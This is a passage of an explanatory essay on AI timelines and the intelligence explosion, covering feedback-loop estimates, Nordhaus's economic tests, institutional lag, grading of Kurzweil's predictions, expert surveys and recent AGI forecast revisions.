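With $s = 0.2$, feedback adds a quarter to what people achieve, and with $s = 0.1$ it adds a ninth. The sum grows without limit only when $s$ reaches 1. A weak feedback loop can therefore speed up progress noticeably while remaining far from an explosion.

Naam's case depends on sharply diminishing returns. He assumes that large gains in AI's measured performance bring much smaller gains in research, that ideas get harder to find, and that sustaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for what its agents accomplish in real work. Each assumption has some support, but his conclusion is sensitive to all of them, and he says better data could change it.

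Most published ratios of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ for AI software lie between 0.8 and 1.9, far above his estimate. The two kinds of number don't measure exactly the same thing, but part of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much past progress was due to research and how much to growing computing power. Counting only improvements that work at any scale would bring Tadepalli's ratio down into Naam's range.

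The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, wrote in his introduction that it rests on many assumptions and that he remains undecided. He also doubts that the question has much practical importance, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion. Five weeks later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which more specifically challenges Naam's claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The finding is still consistent with a feedback loop well below strength 1, especially if spending explains much of the change.

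A bigger weakness is that the estimate describes the loop as it was in September 2026. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more research tasks. Nobody has measured how fast its strength is changing, but if it doubled every year, the loop would close a fivefold gap in a little over two years and a tenfold gap in a little over three.

### Tests in the economy

An explosion large enough to transform daily life should eventually appear in economic data. William Nordhaus, who traced the history of computing costs back to hand calculation, proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that cheap computing can speed up the whole economy only if it can replace other things that people buy and use. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$:

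$$\frac{\text{spending on information}}{\text{spending on everything else}} \propto \left(\frac{\text{price of information}}{\text{price of everything else}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

Suppose the relative price of information falls tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, spending on information relative to everything else roughly triples, and the fast-improving sector gradually comes to make up most of the economy. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, that ratio falls to about a third of its earlier level. Information then becomes cheap, plentiful and a small part of the economy, as food did in rich countries, and growth depends on the sectors that improve slowly.

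Nordhaus looked for several signs of the first case, including accelerating productivity, a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Most of his tests were negative. The ones about capital were positive, but the trends were so slow that he put the singularity about a century or more away.

Current data show a similar split, with larger numbers. Companies are investing nearly $1 trillion in AI chips and data centers in 2026, which raises information technology's share of the capital stock. Workers' share of US business output fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began keeping records in 1947. But productivity growth is still below its postwar pace.

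A building boom would pass the capital tests even if AI made no one more productive, so productivity is the more informative test, but it is slow. If yearly productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point around its trend, and AI raises the trend by one point, it would take about four years for the average to stand clearly above the old trend, by the usual standard of two standard errors. In Li and colleagues' examples, a software explosion is usually over in less than half that time. Ordinary productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they could not yet reveal an explosion that began in an AI company last spring.

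### The pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect a long lag between those abilities and their effects, because they think people and organizations will set the pace more than capability will. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work.

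Electric power is a good precedent for their view. When American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. A hospital that adopts AI likewise has to change its procedures, training and legal responsibilities, and a better model speeds up only some of those changes.

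Someone who expects an explosion could answer that sufficiently capable machines, unlike electric motors, would do the reorganizing themselves or start new companies with no old procedures to change. This reply is plausible for software, where a new company needs little besides computers, but much weaker for hospitals and power grids, where the main obstacle is getting other people's permission.

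AI research is one of the fields where institutions slow adoption least. The companies that build the models use them first, their researchers are eager to do so, and few outsiders have to approve an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore applies much more strongly to the economy than to the feedback loop. A laboratory could pass the turning point while most workplaces are still deciding which AI tools to allow.

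## How accurate have forecasts of the date been?

The earliest forecasts of human-level machines were much too optimistic, but since 2021 forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. Kurzweil's two best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, have not yet arrived. Outside graders judged that fewer than half of his predictions for 2009 were true, and about a quarter of those for 2019. Current forecasts range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

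### The main dates

| Forecaster | Claim | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines can do "any work a man can do" | Wrong in 1985 and still wrong |
| Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common within fifty years | Open until 2038 |
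| Vinge, 1993 | He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came "before 2005 or after 2030" | Right about 2005, open until 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines match the brain's hardware in the 2020s | About right on speed, far short on memory |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open, or already true under easy rules |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity comes in 2045 | Open |

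Only the two forecasts from 1965 have clearly passed their deadlines. Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was plainly wrong. Good claimed only that his forecast was more likely than not to come true, so a single miss is weak evidence about his judgment.

In his paper, Vinge also made the bolder prediction that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That date passed in 2023, but nobody can judge whether he was right, because someone who thinks today's methods will lead to superhuman intelligence can argue that the means already existed by then.

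Chess is the best evidence for forecasting by extrapolation. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. Simon and Newell had almost no record of computer chess to work from, whereas Kurzweil could extend a nearly straight line of computer chess ratings until it reached the champion's rating. Forecasters of human-level AI also have trends to extend, but nobody has established what point on them would match human intelligence.

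Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is hard to judge because some versions of the test are much harder than others. In the test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025, four years ahead of Kurzweil's date, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes a much harder version, on which Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules of that bet, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece.

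### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check. He graded the 2009 predictions himself twice. He counted 108 of them in early 2010, but in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) he counted 147 in the same book.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong then organized an independent check. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A second group of volunteers rated them through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

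| Grader | Statements | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

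Near misses explain only a little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for his own predictions, 86%, and the volunteers' score, 42%. Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it was due to come true within a few years, because he had made his predictions by decade, not by year. His example is the translating telephone. Nobody sold one in June 2009, but phone apps that translated speech appeared by the end of the year. Twelve of his 147 predictions fall into this group, and without them his score drops to 78%.

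Kurzweil worded some of his predictions loosely enough that he could defend them later. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses. He also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and defended that prediction by pointing out that he had never claimed they would be common. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, calls such defenses "lawyerly". He notes that if pocket devices count, the computer had already "disappeared" when Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that it would do so by 2010.

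Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested that some of the volunteers didn't know about recent products, and that people on a skeptical forum may have read Kurzweil uncharitably. The score also depends on how the text is split into predictions. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a grader can count one mistake or four. Several of the least accurate predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality, such as a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch, and were likely to fail together.

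Kurzweil's defenders often say he was right about hardware and wrong only about how quickly people would adopt it. Slow adoption did make some of his predictions wrong. He expected people to produce most text by dictation in 2009. The software existed by then, but most people preferred to type. He also expected most meetings to be remote by 2019, which didn't happen until a few months later, because of a pandemic rather than a new technology.

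Kurzweil's hardware predictions were also mixed. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009, which was about right if graphics cards count. For 2019, he expected a computer that performed $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second to cost $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,100 in 2019 money. Graphics cards at that price could do roughly $5 \times 10^{14}$ at low precision, a fortieth of what he predicted. At one doubling every 1.7 years, he was about nine years too early. He also expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which have not replaced silicon. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil's software predictions had held up better than his hardware predictions, since speech recognition and machine translation became good just before 2019.

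None of these percentages accounts for how difficult the predictions were. One of the 172 statements was that local roads would still be mostly conventional in 2009. The volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong argues that even a score of 30% is much better than chance, because a random specific claim about the future is nearly always false. He is probably right, but chance is easy to beat, and other futurists are a better comparison. Luu's stricter grading in *Futurist predictions* gave Kurzweil 7% and most of the other well-known futurists no more than about 10%. By that standard, Kurzweil's accuracy was ordinary for a futurist, though he rated his own record unusually highly.

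### Forecasts that were too low

Since 2021, people who forecast AI test scores have mostly erred in the opposite direction, predicting scores that were too low. That year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, for June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual best was 50%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that he and the experts he talked to had also expected too little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the next round, which Steinhardt entered, his forecasts and those of the public site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while the professionals' were again the furthest below the actual scores.

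In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test with 169 people, some subject experts and others "superforecasters", who had outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

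Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters did worse than experts on AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, because they expected too much from climate technology.

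The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Claude and Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This is only one event, and a 60% chance by 2040 allows for an early success.

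The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were also too cautious. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

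Forecasters who notice this pattern can overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. A month later, METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at the latest rate, it will be a little over 50 hours by New Year, about twice her first guess and half her second.

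Not all recent forecasts have been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most measures. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend because the test looked hard, and others had expected companies to withhold high hacking scores.

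These misses are evidence against assuming that progress is about to slow. They don't show that forecasts of human-level AI are too late by a similar margin, because researchers choose tests that current models fail, and developers then work on those tests.

### How expert surveys have moved

The longest-running surveys, by Katja Grace and colleagues, ask researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date was 2047 in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered after the release of ChatGPT.

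The 2016 group expected AI to write a passable high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so about three years earlier.

The dates in these surveys also depend heavily on the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap alone is a good reason not to treat either date as a measurement.

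The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence). The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

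The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to about 2057:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 62.5\%$$

The date has to be late enough to cover 62.5% of the conditional probability, and that point lies halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065. (This treats the panel's medians as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

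80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert. It found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

### The AI Futures Project and Sentinel

The shortest of the prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its dates have moved in both directions within two years:

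| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario has automated coding and then superintelligence in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coding in mid-2028, moved forward from late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

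The rows describe different milestones, so the forecast dates have shifted less than they appear to have. Kokotajlo also said that the group already expected a date later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Still, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) added three to five years to its earlier model's date for automated coding, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the 2034 date as a delay. In February 2026, the group found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates began to move earlier again.

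Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the latest and largest change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on, after dismissing all its human researchers, than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect such AI to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

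Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive they had, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then extended several trends:

- The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
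- Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028.

The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because all three trends rely on data from one company. Lifland and colleagues also reran their old model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027. But the model had given that result less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may well be wrong, and the few histories they kept came from it. The team looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion.

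Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the METR study should not have surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration.

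### Where the forecasters part

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from timing and definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered six months before the METR study came out, and they were predicting when a machine would excel at every office job, not only at AI research.

The rest comes from the last two steps of the argument. Few of these forecasters expect computing to stop growing in the next few years. They disagree, at the third step, about whether AI's gains on measurable tasks will carry over to research as a whole. The simplest extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues gives a date of 2027 without any further speed-up, but it assumes that AI's "research taste", its ability to judge which ideas are worth trying, will keep improving at the recent pace. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real work, the superhuman researcher will come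 later than benchmark trends imply.

The fourth step matters most for what happens afterward. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to a machine that beats experts at nearly everything within months requires a strong feedback loop. Someone who expects a weak one could accept that an automated researcher will arrive in 2028 and still expect AGI to take decades longer.

### What a track record can show

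A few right or wrong dates provide very little evidence about how reliable a forecasting method is. If one method is right 80% of the time and another 50%, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 25 independent forecasts. Only two of the forecasts of human-level AI in the table have clearly come due.

Kurzweil's 147 predictions don't solve this problem, because most of them follow from one theory. If the correlation between any two of $n$ predictions is $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

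$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 147$ and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine.

Short-range forecasts of test scores and chip prices are much easier to evaluate than forecasts of the date, because there are many of them and their outcomes are known soon. A good record on them supports extending the trend, but the date depends on how far along the trend human-level reasoning lies, which that record doesn't show.

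A forecast can also get the date right for the wrong reasons. Kurzweil expected machines to converse like people by 2029, partly because he thought engineers would have copied the workings of the brain by then. Language models learned to converse from text, without engineers first understanding how the brain works. If a language model wins his bet for him, he will still have been wrong about much of the method, so the win will add little support to his date of 2045.
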